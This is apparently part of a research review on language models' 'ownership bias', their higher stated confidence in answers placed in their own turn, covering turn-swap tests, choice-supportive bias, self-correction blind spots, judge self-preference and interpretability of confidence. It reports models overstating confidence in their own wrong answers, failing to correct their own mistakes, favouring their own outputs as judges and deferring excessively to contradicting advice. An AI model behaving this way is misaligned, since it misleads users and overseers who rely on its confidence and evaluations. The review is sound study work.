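For GPT-5.2, the ECE rose significantly on all three measures, by 0.077 for P(True), 0.087 for stated percentages and 0.113 for the verbal scale. The Brier score rose by 0.042, 0.047 and 0.095 respectively, but only the rise for the verbal scale was significant. Among the open-weight models a rise of 0.011 was significant, so the team probably used far fewer questions for GPT-5.2, and its figures are less precise.

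### Whether the model trusts itself more or the user less

A difference in confidence between two turns doesn't show whether the model is too confident in its own answers, too doubtful of the user's, or both.

The earlier results without a chat template are a rough reference point, because a plain prompt doesn't attribute the answer to either the user or the assistant. With the answer in the assistant turn, the template raised the tuned models' average ECE by 0.016 for P(True), 0.059 for stated percentages and 0.048 for the verbal scale. Moving the answer to the user turn then lowered it by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261. ECE is therefore lower with the answer in the user turn than with the plain prompt, and this difference makes up most of the gap between the user-turn and assistant-turn results.

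In this comparison, the effect looks more like extra caution about a user's answer than extra trust in the model's own. The comparison is loose because it uses ECE rather than confidence, and developers train these models on templates, not plain prompts. Still, it means that the term "ownership bias" describes a difference between turns without explaining it.

The comparison also shows that nearly all of the template's harm to calibration in Llama 3.1 70B comes from something other than the bias. The template raised the ECE of stated percentages by 0.200, and moving the answer to the user turn reduced it by only 0.020.

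Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the bias as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. They point out that a tendency to agree with users would produce the opposite pattern. However, using a different test, *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* reports a significant bias toward the user in instruction-tuned open-weight models.

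### Other differences between the prompts

The two printed prompts differ in at least three ways besides the position of the answer, which the paper describes as the only difference.

One version of the request uses "your answer" and the other uses "the answer", so only the first explicitly identifies the model as the author. If that wording alone raises confidence, the published figures overstate the effect of the turn the answer appears in.

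Some evidence suggests that the wording matters little. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the security risk of computer code from 0 to 10. When the code was in a user turn, a model's average rating usually changed by less than half a point depending on whether it was told that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Putting the code in the model's own earlier turn changed ratings much more. However, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model's tendency to stick to a visible first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Neither study measured confidence as the turn-swap test does, so the effect of "your" in that test is still unknown.

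The opening line, "Answer the following multiple-choice question", makes the supplied answer look like a reply to an instruction. The phrase "(with answer)" might suggest a textbook with an answer key, which would raise confidence in the user-turn version and make the measured difference too small. It might also suggest an exercise in checking answers, which would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the error is hard to guess.

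The two versions differ in their number of turns. The assistant-turn version has a completed exchange followed by a new question, while the user-turn version is a single message. A follow-up question might make a model more likely to stand by its answer, or it might signal doubt about the answer. Either effect would contribute to the measured difference, even if who wrote the answer had no effect on the model.

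On the verbal scale, the team's correction for label length, which uses a neutral prompt without the question, can change which label scores highest. Suppose "high" has a probability of 0.5 in the real prompt and 0.6 in the neutral one, while "very high" has 0.3 and 0.1. The model would normally reply "high", but the corrected scores are −0.18 for "high" and 1.10 for "very high", so the test records "very high". The verbal scale produced the largest rises, but someone who reads the model's replies may see a different rise.

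How much these problems matter depends on how the result is used. A developer who wants a lower confidence figure can copy the whole user-turn prompt without knowing which part of it works. But the test can't show that the turn alone causes a rise of 16 to 27 points.

### Answers the model would not have chosen

In the multiple-choice test, the experimenter presents each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer. The model would have chosen only one of them, so three-quarters of these answers are ones it would not have given.

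The test supplies the same four options in both turns, so the two sets of answers don't differ in quality. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because a model's real answers are more likely to be right than the alternatives and therefore deserve more confidence.

It also makes the result harder to apply. A user wants to know about the answer the model chose, and the published average may be a poor guide to that answer. An average rise of 18.1 points could come from no rise for the chosen option and 24.1 points for each other option, or from 40 points for the chosen option and 10.8 for each other option. A small rise for the chosen option is plausible where confidence in it is already high, since an answer with 95% confidence in the user turn can rise by at most 5 points.

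The open-ended tests are closer to ordinary use because, according to the paper, the models generated the answers themselves. On open-ended MMLU, the rises were 7.5, 16.5 and 19.6 points, all smaller than on the multiple-choice version. These are better estimates than the headline figure for someone checking a chat model's real answers, although the change of format may explain part of the difference.

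Other experiments show that models react to whether an answer is the one they chose, even when nobody tells them which answer is theirs. Kim and Kang inserted answers in the assistant turn and let the model write only the probability. Reinserting the model's own answer changed its stated confidence by 2.2 points or less, so the insertion itself has little effect. On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen2.5-3B, whose stated confidence fell by a similar amount when a correct answer or a plausible wrong one replaced its own wrong answer.

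An answer can therefore be the model's own because it is in the assistant turn or because it is the one the model would give. The turn-swap test changes only the first. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the two effects may reinforce each other, because the models they tested favoured earlier assistant turns most when they had generated the content themselves. If that holds for confidence, a test with supplied answers would underestimate the bias in ordinary use. However, confidence has limited room to rise when it is already high, which has the opposite effect, and only a direct measurement can show which effect is larger.

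### A cleaner version of the test

A better test would change one thing at a time. The simplest design crosses the position of the answer with the wording of the request and always uses the same opening line, such as "Here is a multiple-choice question". The figures in this table are invented.

| Average confidence | "your answer" | "the answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the assistant turn | 78% | 74% |
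| Answer in the user turn | 66% | 60% |

The published test compares only the assistant turn with the wording "your answer" and the user turn with the wording "the answer", a difference of 18 points. In the full table, changing only the turn makes a difference of 12 points with "your answer" and 14 points with "the answer". Changing only the wording makes a difference of 4 points in the assistant turn and 6 in the user turn. If the turn had almost no effect with "the answer", the bias would depend on telling the model that the answer is its own.

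Researchers already ask models about "your answer" in a user turn, though the wording may seem odd. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a new prompt that gives the model a question and its earlier choice, labelled "Your previous answer", and asks for its confidence.

To give every version the same number of turns, the experimenter can add a short assistant reply such as "OK" after a user turn that contains the answer, then ask for the model's confidence in a second user turn. Every version then has a finished exchange before the confidence request. The model might treat "OK" as agreement, so the user-turn versions are worth running with and without it.

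The model should also answer each question normally before the test, so that the experimenter knows which option it would choose. The results can then be reported separately for four groups:

- chosen answers that are right
- chosen answers that are wrong
- other options that are right
- other options that are wrong.

The rise in confidence for chosen wrong answers matters most, because a confidence threshold is meant to catch these mistakes. Comparing AUROC across the chosen answers in each turn would show whether moving the answer helps identify the wrong ones or only lowers every confidence score.

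The four judgements about each question are related, so the analysis should resample whole questions, not individual judgements. As a rough guide to sample size, suppose the difference between two versions varies across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would be about ±3 points. That is precise enough to detect most of the published rises, but not one of 1.5 points.

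None of this requires token probabilities. A tester with only text access can use the percentages the model states, if the interface accepts an assistant turn written by someone else. With a verbal scale, the tester should record both the label the model writes and any corrected label.

### Replications and newer models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, and no one seems to have published a replication of their exact test. Kim and Kang included Qwen3.5-9B, which is newer than GPT-5.2, but they always kept the answer in the assistant turn. The size of the bias in the latest models is therefore unknown.

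The closest independent evidence is from Khullar and colleagues, who tested 10 models from the Claude, Gemini, Gemma and GPT families. In their main experiments, models rated code and other actions that appeared either in a user turn or in an earlier assistant turn. The models often gave better ratings to actions in an assistant turn, and the difference was larger for bad code. When models rated whether their own code was correct, the AUROC fell from 0.99 for code in a user turn to 0.92 for code in an earlier assistant turn. If the same happens with factual answers, the position of an answer affects how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as the average level of confidence.

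In the multiple-choice experiment, the model rates every option, chooses one, and then rates them all again. If all the ratings rise equally, the cause is probably the repetition, whereas a larger rise for the chosen option suggests that the model favours its own choice. The questions included 1,200 from MMLU and 1,000 invented ones with no correct answer, where knowledge can't explain a preference. Models favoured the option they had chosen, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with code.

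The effect sometimes reversed when the models judged text that someone else had written. Seven of the 10 models judged the harmfulness of such essays more harshly, on average, when the essays appeared as their own. Gemma 3 27B was the harshest, although it had rises of 16 to 32 points in the turn-swap test on MMLU. The bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues consistently found may therefore be specific to judging factual answers.

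Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a more closely matched pair of prompts to study whether models correct mistakes. The same wrong answer appears either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and only the position of the role marker differs. The score is the share of correction ability that is lost when the mistake is in the model's reply:

1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the reply / accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

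For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time in one case and 28.4% in the other has a score of 64.5%. This was also the average score for 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering.

This supports the idea that position alone can change how a model treats an answer, even without the word "your". But the experiment measures correction rather than confidence, and a model that has just finished an answer may simply end its turn. Tsui also notes that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of position in the conversation, because the model continues an existing turn in one case and starts a new one in the other.

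Tsui found that the gap was small, and sometimes reversed, in reasoning models, but Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce its bias. Anyone testing a model that can reason before it answers should run the turn-swap test both with and without reasoning.

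## Ruling out copying, familiarity and deference to the user

The turn-swap test shows that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant turn, but it doesn't show why. At least six explanations are possible, and each predicts a different result.

| Explanation | How it would work | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | The model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is right | The bias disappears when the prompt credits the answer to someone else |
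| Copying | The model repeats a visible answer without considering the question | The model keeps an obviously wrong answer as often as a right one |
| In-context information | Text in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training | The bias disappears when the prompt also contains the facts needed to answer |
| Familiarity | The model favours answers it would have produced itself | Its own answers get more confidence even when position is the same and no author is named |
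| Training habit | Tuning data rarely show an assistant correcting itself | The bias shrinks after training on examples of correction |
| Deference | The model trusts or wants to agree with the user | The same answer gets more confidence in the user turn |

Both versions of the turn-swap test show the same answer, so copying, in-context information and familiarity should affect both about equally. None of these alone explains why average confidence is 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer is in the assistant turn. They matter more in experiments that hide an answer or compare different answers, and they could add to ownership bias in ordinary use.

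### Self-consistency

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they did not test it separately.

A student who finds an old answer in their own handwriting can reasonably treat it as evidence, since they may have known something then that they have forgotten. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it can judge the question again with the same knowledge. If it also treats its earlier answer as evidence, it counts that knowledge twice.

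Suppose a model assigns an answer a 40% chance of being right, or odds of 2 to 3, from the question alone. It then counts the fact that it gave this answer as evidence, on the assumption that it is twice as likely to give an answer when the answer is right as when it is wrong. The odds become 4 to 3, and its confidence rises to 57% without any new information. In the multiple-choice version of the turn-swap test, this inference is false because the experimenter wrote the answer.

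### Hiding the model's first answer

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London published a more direct test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (July 2025). They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for the town of Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was about 50% above or below the right one, and the main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly.

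The experiment had four steps:

1. The model chooses an option. The team takes the probability of the chosen letter, after a temperature adjustment, as its initial confidence.
2. A new conversation repeats the question. The model's turn contains either its first answer or "xx".
3. A user turn reports the advice of another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or is also replaced by "xx".
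4. The model gives a final answer, and the team measures its confidence in the option it chose first.

The adviser was fictional, so the team could freely set its answer and accuracy. Because the second conversation starts afresh, a model that sees "xx" has no record of its first choice. Researchers can't hide a first choice from people this way, because people remember their answers.

The team ran 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B changed its mind. The 12% is an estimate from the published averages.

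| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Close to 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The row without advice is the clearest, because the only useful information the second prompt adds is the model's own answer. The model sometimes changed its answer when the first one was hidden, because of random sampling and small differences in wording, but never when it was visible.

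Across all conditions, confidence in the first choice was 0.21 higher when the answer was visible. The team also compared the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which would keep its initial confidence if it received no advice. Without advice, Gemma's final confidence was within 0.001 of this standard when its answer was hidden and 0.210 above it when the answer was visible.

Psychologists call the human version of this choice-supportive bias. Kumaran's team cites a 2007 experiment in which people first judged the general direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates shifted towards their first judgement.

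Other models showed the same pattern.

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the answer is visible (points) | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | Not measured |

OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, also tended to keep a visible answer, so the tendency isn't limited to models that reply directly. Its interface didn't return the probabilities needed to measure confidence. A fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with that answer than when it disagreed, so the team did not analyse the model further.

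All of these models are now old, but later work gives the finding some support. Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva reported the same bias in a 2026 version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* describes tests of 19 models on tasks adapted from human studies and concludes that models may evaluate options in favor of their first choice.

The experiment compares showing an earlier answer with hiding it, while the turn-swap test always shows the answer and changes where it appears. By itself, the experiment shows only that seeing an earlier answer raises confidence. Further controls are needed to show that it matters whose answer it is.

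### Controls for copying and in-context information

A model that simply repeated the answer letter shown to it would rarely change its answer. Copying would also raise its measured confidence, because the team measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter. The control for copying therefore matters for both results, although the team thinks copying could not explain the rise in confidence.

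For this control, the team asked the model which of two two-digit numbers is even, a task it always gets right. In one condition, they replaced the model's visible answer with the wrong one. A model that copied without reading the question would keep the wrong answer as often as the right one. Gemma 3 12B changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time.

The model was clearly reading the question, so copying alone can't explain the bias. But it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a trivial task, and copying may be more common on hard questions, where the model has less reason to reject the visible answer.

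The second control addressed the possibility that the model relies on the first answer just because text in the prompt has more influence than recalled facts. In the main experiment, the first answer is in the prompt, but the model has to recall the latitude from its training.

The team therefore invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so both the answer and the facts were in the prompt. Accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as before. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

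The gap of 16.0 points is a little smaller than the original 19.4. The main text reports that this difference is not significant, but a figure caption reports that it is. Either way, most of the bias remained, so in-context information can explain only a small part of it.

### Crediting the answer to another model

In the third control, Gemma 3 12B read in its prompt that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. It changed its mind in 33.2% of trials with that answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The difference is not significant, so the bias was no longer detectable.

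This result is the best evidence for self-consistency, because copying and in-context information should have the same effect whoever wrote the answer. The published prompt for this control changes only the wording of the second user turn, which suggests that the answer stayed in the model's own turn. If so, placing the answer there was not enough to cause the bias once the prompt named another author.

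The control has two weaknesses. The new wording also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which might make any reader more willing to reject its answer. And the reported result is how often the model changed its answer, so the rise in confidence may not have disappeared.

The result also seems to conflict with the finding of Khullar and colleagues that position in the conversation generally matters more than stated authorship. The two findings are compatible if a model treats everything in the assistant turn as its own unless the prompt attributes it to someone else. Naming another author could then cancel the bias in the assistant turn, while the words "you wrote this" would do little to create it in the user turn. Nobody has tested both changes in one experiment that measures confidence. The crossed design described earlier would do this if it included a version that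 credits the answer to another model.

### Familiar answers

A model may also be more confident in its own answers because it would rate them as plausible whoever wrote them. It chose its answer because it rated that answer as likely, so it will probably rate the same answer highly again.

Kim and Kang tested this in their experiment with inserted answers, which kept the position the same and never named an author in the prompt. The table shows the difference in stated confidence between two answers to the same question, in percentage points. The results combine five models and four datasets.

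| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +4.4 | 3.7 to 5.0 |
| Reference answer minus own wrong answer | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Reference answer minus another model's wrong answer | +3.6 | 2.9 to 4.2 |
| Own right answer minus a differently worded reference answer | +0.5 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

The first three rows cover 9,359 cases in which the model answered wrongly. The models gave slightly more confidence to their own wrong answers than to the correct ones. The reference answer to an unrelated question got only 18.3% on average, so the models weren't giving high confidence to everything.

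Wording had a larger effect. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and Kim and Kang compared the main form with the first alternative. Where the two differed, the models gave the main form 15.2 points more confidence. They also tended to use the main form themselves. It matched their own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. When the alternative was used as the correct answer, the models gave it 1.9 points less confidence than they gave another model's wrong answer.

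These results suggest that familiarity explains the preference for a model's own wrong answers. Kim and Kang conclude that the preference may reflect agreement with the model's beliefs rather than a sense of authorship. However, every answer in the experiment was in the assistant turn, where a model might assume it wrote them. Familiar wording could strengthen that assumption, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

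Familiarity is a poor explanation for the turn-swap results, because that test uses the same answers in both turns. The 4.4-point preference is also much smaller than the 18.1-point average rise in stated percentages, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

### Self-preference in models that judge text

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others, and such judges tend to favour their own responses, a tendency called self-preference. It resembles ownership bias, but the judge is choosing between different texts, so it may prefer its own response because that response is better.

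Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two with a reference judgement from three other strong models:

self-preference score = judge's win rate for its own responses − reference win rate for the same responses

For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own responses to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of comparisons, while the reference judges preferred Qwen's responses in 54.5%. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its own responses, with a score of −2.2 points. A comparison with the Llama model alone, which preferred Qwen's responses in 50.0%, would have made Qwen look biased toward itself.

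Chen and colleagues found self-preference in base models as well as tuned ones. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference score of 25.6 points, and the tuned version had a score of 0.2. They also found that rewriting both responses in the same style reduced self-preference, which fits an explanation based on familiar wording. In another pairing, this rewriting lowered the base model's score from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

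A small model's high score can mean that it can't tell good responses from bad ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points against a far larger model, but a judge that chose at random would give its own responses a win rate of 50%. If the reference judges gave those responses a win rate of 8%, random choice alone would produce a score of 42. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models score lower partly because they are better judges.

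Self-preference also seems to change with model size differently from ownership bias. It was weaker in larger models, whereas stated percentages in the turn-swap test rose more in the larger Qwen and Gemma models. The comparison is incomplete because no one has published a turn-swap test on base models.

### Mistakes in the assistant turn

The training-habit explanation comes from research on self-correction. In the experiment by Tsui described earlier, 14 models were on average 64.5% less able to correct a mistake when it was in their own reply than when it was in the user's message, which Tsui calls a blind spot.

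The mistakes came from three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems, and 448 harder mathematics problems with actual errors made by language models. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the supplied answer was 3. The model pointed out the error when it was in the user's message but ended its turn without comment when it was in its own reply, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

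The average blind spot was 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction and tracking objects. The commercial models Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 also had blind spots, of 52.5% and 41.4% respectively.

The effect is harder to measure with mistakes the model made itself. By definition, the model corrected none of these in its own reply, so the usual score would always be 100%. Tsui instead measured the percentage the model caught when they appeared in the user's message, which was between 4.3% and 10.8%.

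This is much lower than 64.5%, but the 64.5% is a share of the mistakes a model can correct, while the 4.3% to 10.8% is a share of all its uncorrected mistakes, including those it lacks the knowledge to fix. Tsui treats the lower range as the minimum share of mistakes that the model could have caught. Some of these corrections may come from having a second attempt, regardless of where the mistake appears. The lower range is the more realistic guide for finding a chat model's real errors, and it suggests that moving an answer to the user turn will expose only a small share of them.

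#### The tuning data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in tuning. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished replies, so the examples rarely include an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it.

To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five common instruction datasets, the typical reply contained none, and 95% of replies contained at most one. In two large datasets of replies from reasoning models, the median reply contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

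Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,306 examples from the first of those reasoning datasets. The table shows the model's blind spot before and after.

| Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 8.8% |
| School mathematics | 97.1% | 34.7% |
| Harder mathematics | 88.9% | 21.2% |

The average fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking its work. But almost any training that encourages checking should reduce the blind spot, so the result is only moderate evidence that missing examples caused the blind spot.

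The same explanation could apply to confidence. If nearly every assistant turn in the tuning data is correct and never revised, a model could learn that text in assistant turns is usually right. It would then show ownership bias without inferring anything about its earlier confidence. Tsui did not measure confidence, but the explanation would be easy to check by running the turn-swap test before and after this kind of fine-tuning. If it is correct, the difference between the turns should shrink.

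#### The conversational-role direction

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Tsui recorded these at the last token of each mistake, with the mistake in the model's reply and in the user's message, and averaged the difference:

d = average of (activations in the reply − activations in the user's message)

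Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. To test whether it affects behaviour, Tsui left the mistake in the reply but subtracted a multiple of d from the activations at layer 13, which made them more like those for a user's mistake. As the multiple increased from 1 to 3, the models generally corrected more mistakes, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was only 18% and there was little room for improvement. Adding d, or using a random direction of the same size, generally had little effect or made correction less common.

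The direction came from the school mathematics problems but also worked on the other two sets, so it doesn't depend on the content of those problems. At a multiple of 5 the results were less reliable, and the Llama model sometimes wrote an assistant header before its correction, as if its own text had been a message from the user.

This is good evidence that the two models represent whose turn a mistake is in, and that this representation affects whether they correct it. It doesn't show that the same direction changes stated confidence, which may depend on other circuits.

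#### The effect of "Wait"

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B got 11.7% of the problems right when its reply contained the mistake and 86.8% when "Wait" followed the mistake. With reasoning on, it got 84.3% right.

Tsui measured how far "Wait" moves the activations along the conversational-role direction. The shift towards the user's side was only 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, on the scale where steering used multiples of 1 to 3. So "Wait" must work mostly through some other mechanism.

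This weakens the case for treating the blind spot as a form of ownership bias. When "Wait" is added to the assistant's reply, the mistake is still in that reply, yet the model usually corrects it. Much of the blind spot may therefore come from the model treating its reply as finished and ending its turn. That can't happen in the turn-swap test, where the model always has to judge the answer in response to a new question. So the self-correction results are a poor guide to the size of the effect on confidence.

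### Deference to the user

Chat models often agree with the user's opinions even when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Sycophancy should raise the model's confidence in the user's answer. The turn-swap results are the opposite, so sycophancy can't explain them.

But this doesn't rule out sycophancy. In the turn-swap test, the user supplies a question and an answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The user never claims to believe the answer, so there is no opinion for the model to agree with. The model might respond differently to a user who wrote "I think it's A".

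Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in the same models. As well as favouring their own visible answers, the models reacted too strongly to advice that contradicted them. An ideal reasoner would combine its initial confidence p in an option with the adviser's stated accuracy a. If the adviser chooses the other option, the new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall 17 points, to 63%. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In this example, its confidence would fall 43 points, to 37%, and it would switch to the other option.

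The same formula implies that the reasoner should keep its answer whenever its initial confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the lowest initial confidence at which Gemma kept its hidden answer at least half the time.

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence an ideal reasoner needs | Confidence Gemma 3 12B needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
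| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time is guessing, so its advice should have no effect. Gemma still followed that advice at least half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.77.

Opposing advice also had 2.0 times the ideal influence when the first answer was visible, after the team subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice had 3.40 times the ideal influence on Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 times on GPT-4o.

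Advice that agreed with Gemma 3 12B's answer changed its confidence by only about 1.1 times the ideal amount. Kumaran's team argues that this doesn't fit ordinary sycophancy, which should make the model overreact to agreement as well as disagreement. They propose a separate oversensitivity to contradiction, perhaps caused by training on human preferences.

The difference between the two ratios is less informative because confidence can't go above 100%. In the example, advice that agrees should raise confidence from 80% to 90%. Even a jump to 100% would be only about 1.9 times the ideal change, so a ratio of 2.58 would be impossible. The experiment also can't show how the models would respond to the user's own opinion, because the user relayed advice from another model.

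Ownership bias and deference can operate at the same time. Seeing its first answer reduced how often Gemma 3 12B changed its mind after opposing advice from 85.0% to 39.2%. For GPT-4o, it reduced that rate only from 87.9% to 83.8%, but with no advice, it reduced the rate from 35.2% to 0.7%.

The turn-swap test measures the effect of ownership minus the effect of deference. If ownership adds 25 points to an answer in the assistant turn and deference adds 7 points to one in the user turn, the measured difference is 18. If ownership adds 10 and deference 20, the model appears to favour the user by 10 points even though it has an ownership bias. A third version of the prompt, in which the user says they believe the answer, would help to separate the two effects. Comparing it with the ordinary user-turn version would show how much confidence rises when the user expresses a belief.

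## Tracing how a model produces its stated confidence

Most of the experiments so far infer the cause of a model's confidence from its replies. Interpretability researchers study the activations inside the model instead, mainly with three methods:

- In probing, they train a simple formula to predict something, such as stated confidence, from the activations.
- In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes.
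- In steering, as in Tsui's experiment, they add a direction to the activations or subtract it.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, while patching and steering test whether the model uses it.

Research has found that a model works out its stated confidence from its answer, but also that this confidence hardly depends on the answer. These findings seem to conflict.

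### Confidence stored after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, first answered trivia questions. A new prompt then contained, in this order:

1. a line telling the model that it had previously provided the answer below
2. the question and the answer
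3. a line break
4. ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain"
5. the word "Confidence" and a colon, after which the model chose a label.

A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the request that comes later. If those activations affect the label, the model must have started to evaluate the answer before the request.

The team found that steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon had the strongest effect in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the one just before the answer.

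In the patching experiment, the team replaced the answer with an uninformative average of other answers, which reduced the model's confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations in a single layer at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing so one token later recovered none.

To test whether the line-break activations simply represent the content of the answer, the team copied them from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence on a high-confidence question, while activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect.

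The team then traced how confidence information moves through the model by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws information from earlier tokens. In a short version of the prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the confidence scores, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to gather confidence information from the answer tokens, store it just after the answer and retrieve it when asked for its confidence.

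The stored signal includes more than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

Most of these effects are partial, so this is probably the main route but not the only one. The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, disrupting the line break had no more effect than the control, probably because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

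### What the stored signal predicts

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that the activations after an answer also predict whether a model will detect its mistake and which mistakes it can correct.

A model's activations just after it answers can predict whether it will stand by the answer better than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt offering this choice, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

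Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across eight models. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible result for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Probes could predict both accuracy and stated confidence from the activations, but the directions for the two were almost unrelated. A model can therefore contain useful information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

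### A small set of components that raises confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of a model that make it confident in wrong answers. The team studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA (questions about people, places and works), MMLU and NQOpen (questions from Google searches). Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

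For each wrong answer, the team made a second prompt that replaced it with the correct answer in the same assistant turn and changed nothing else. They measured how strongly the model preferred six high confidence scores, from 70 to 99, over six low ones, from 0 to 30. They selected the cases where the correct answer sharply reduced this preference and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the change.

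Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high scores. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and eight of Qwen's top ten were the same on all three tests.

To reduce overconfidence, the team averaged the difference in each top component's activations between the two prompts, then subtracted a multiple of that average from the component's activations while the model rated its confidence. The table shows the lowest ECE they reached on each full test.

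| Model | Test | ECE without steering | ECE with steering | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.6 |

These large improvements are good evidence that the components affect stated confidence. But the best multiple was chosen on the same questions used for the score, so the gain may be smaller when the multiple is chosen in advance.

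Also, the multiple with the lowest ECE isn't always the best choice. For Llama on PopQA, raising the multiple from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering probably removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

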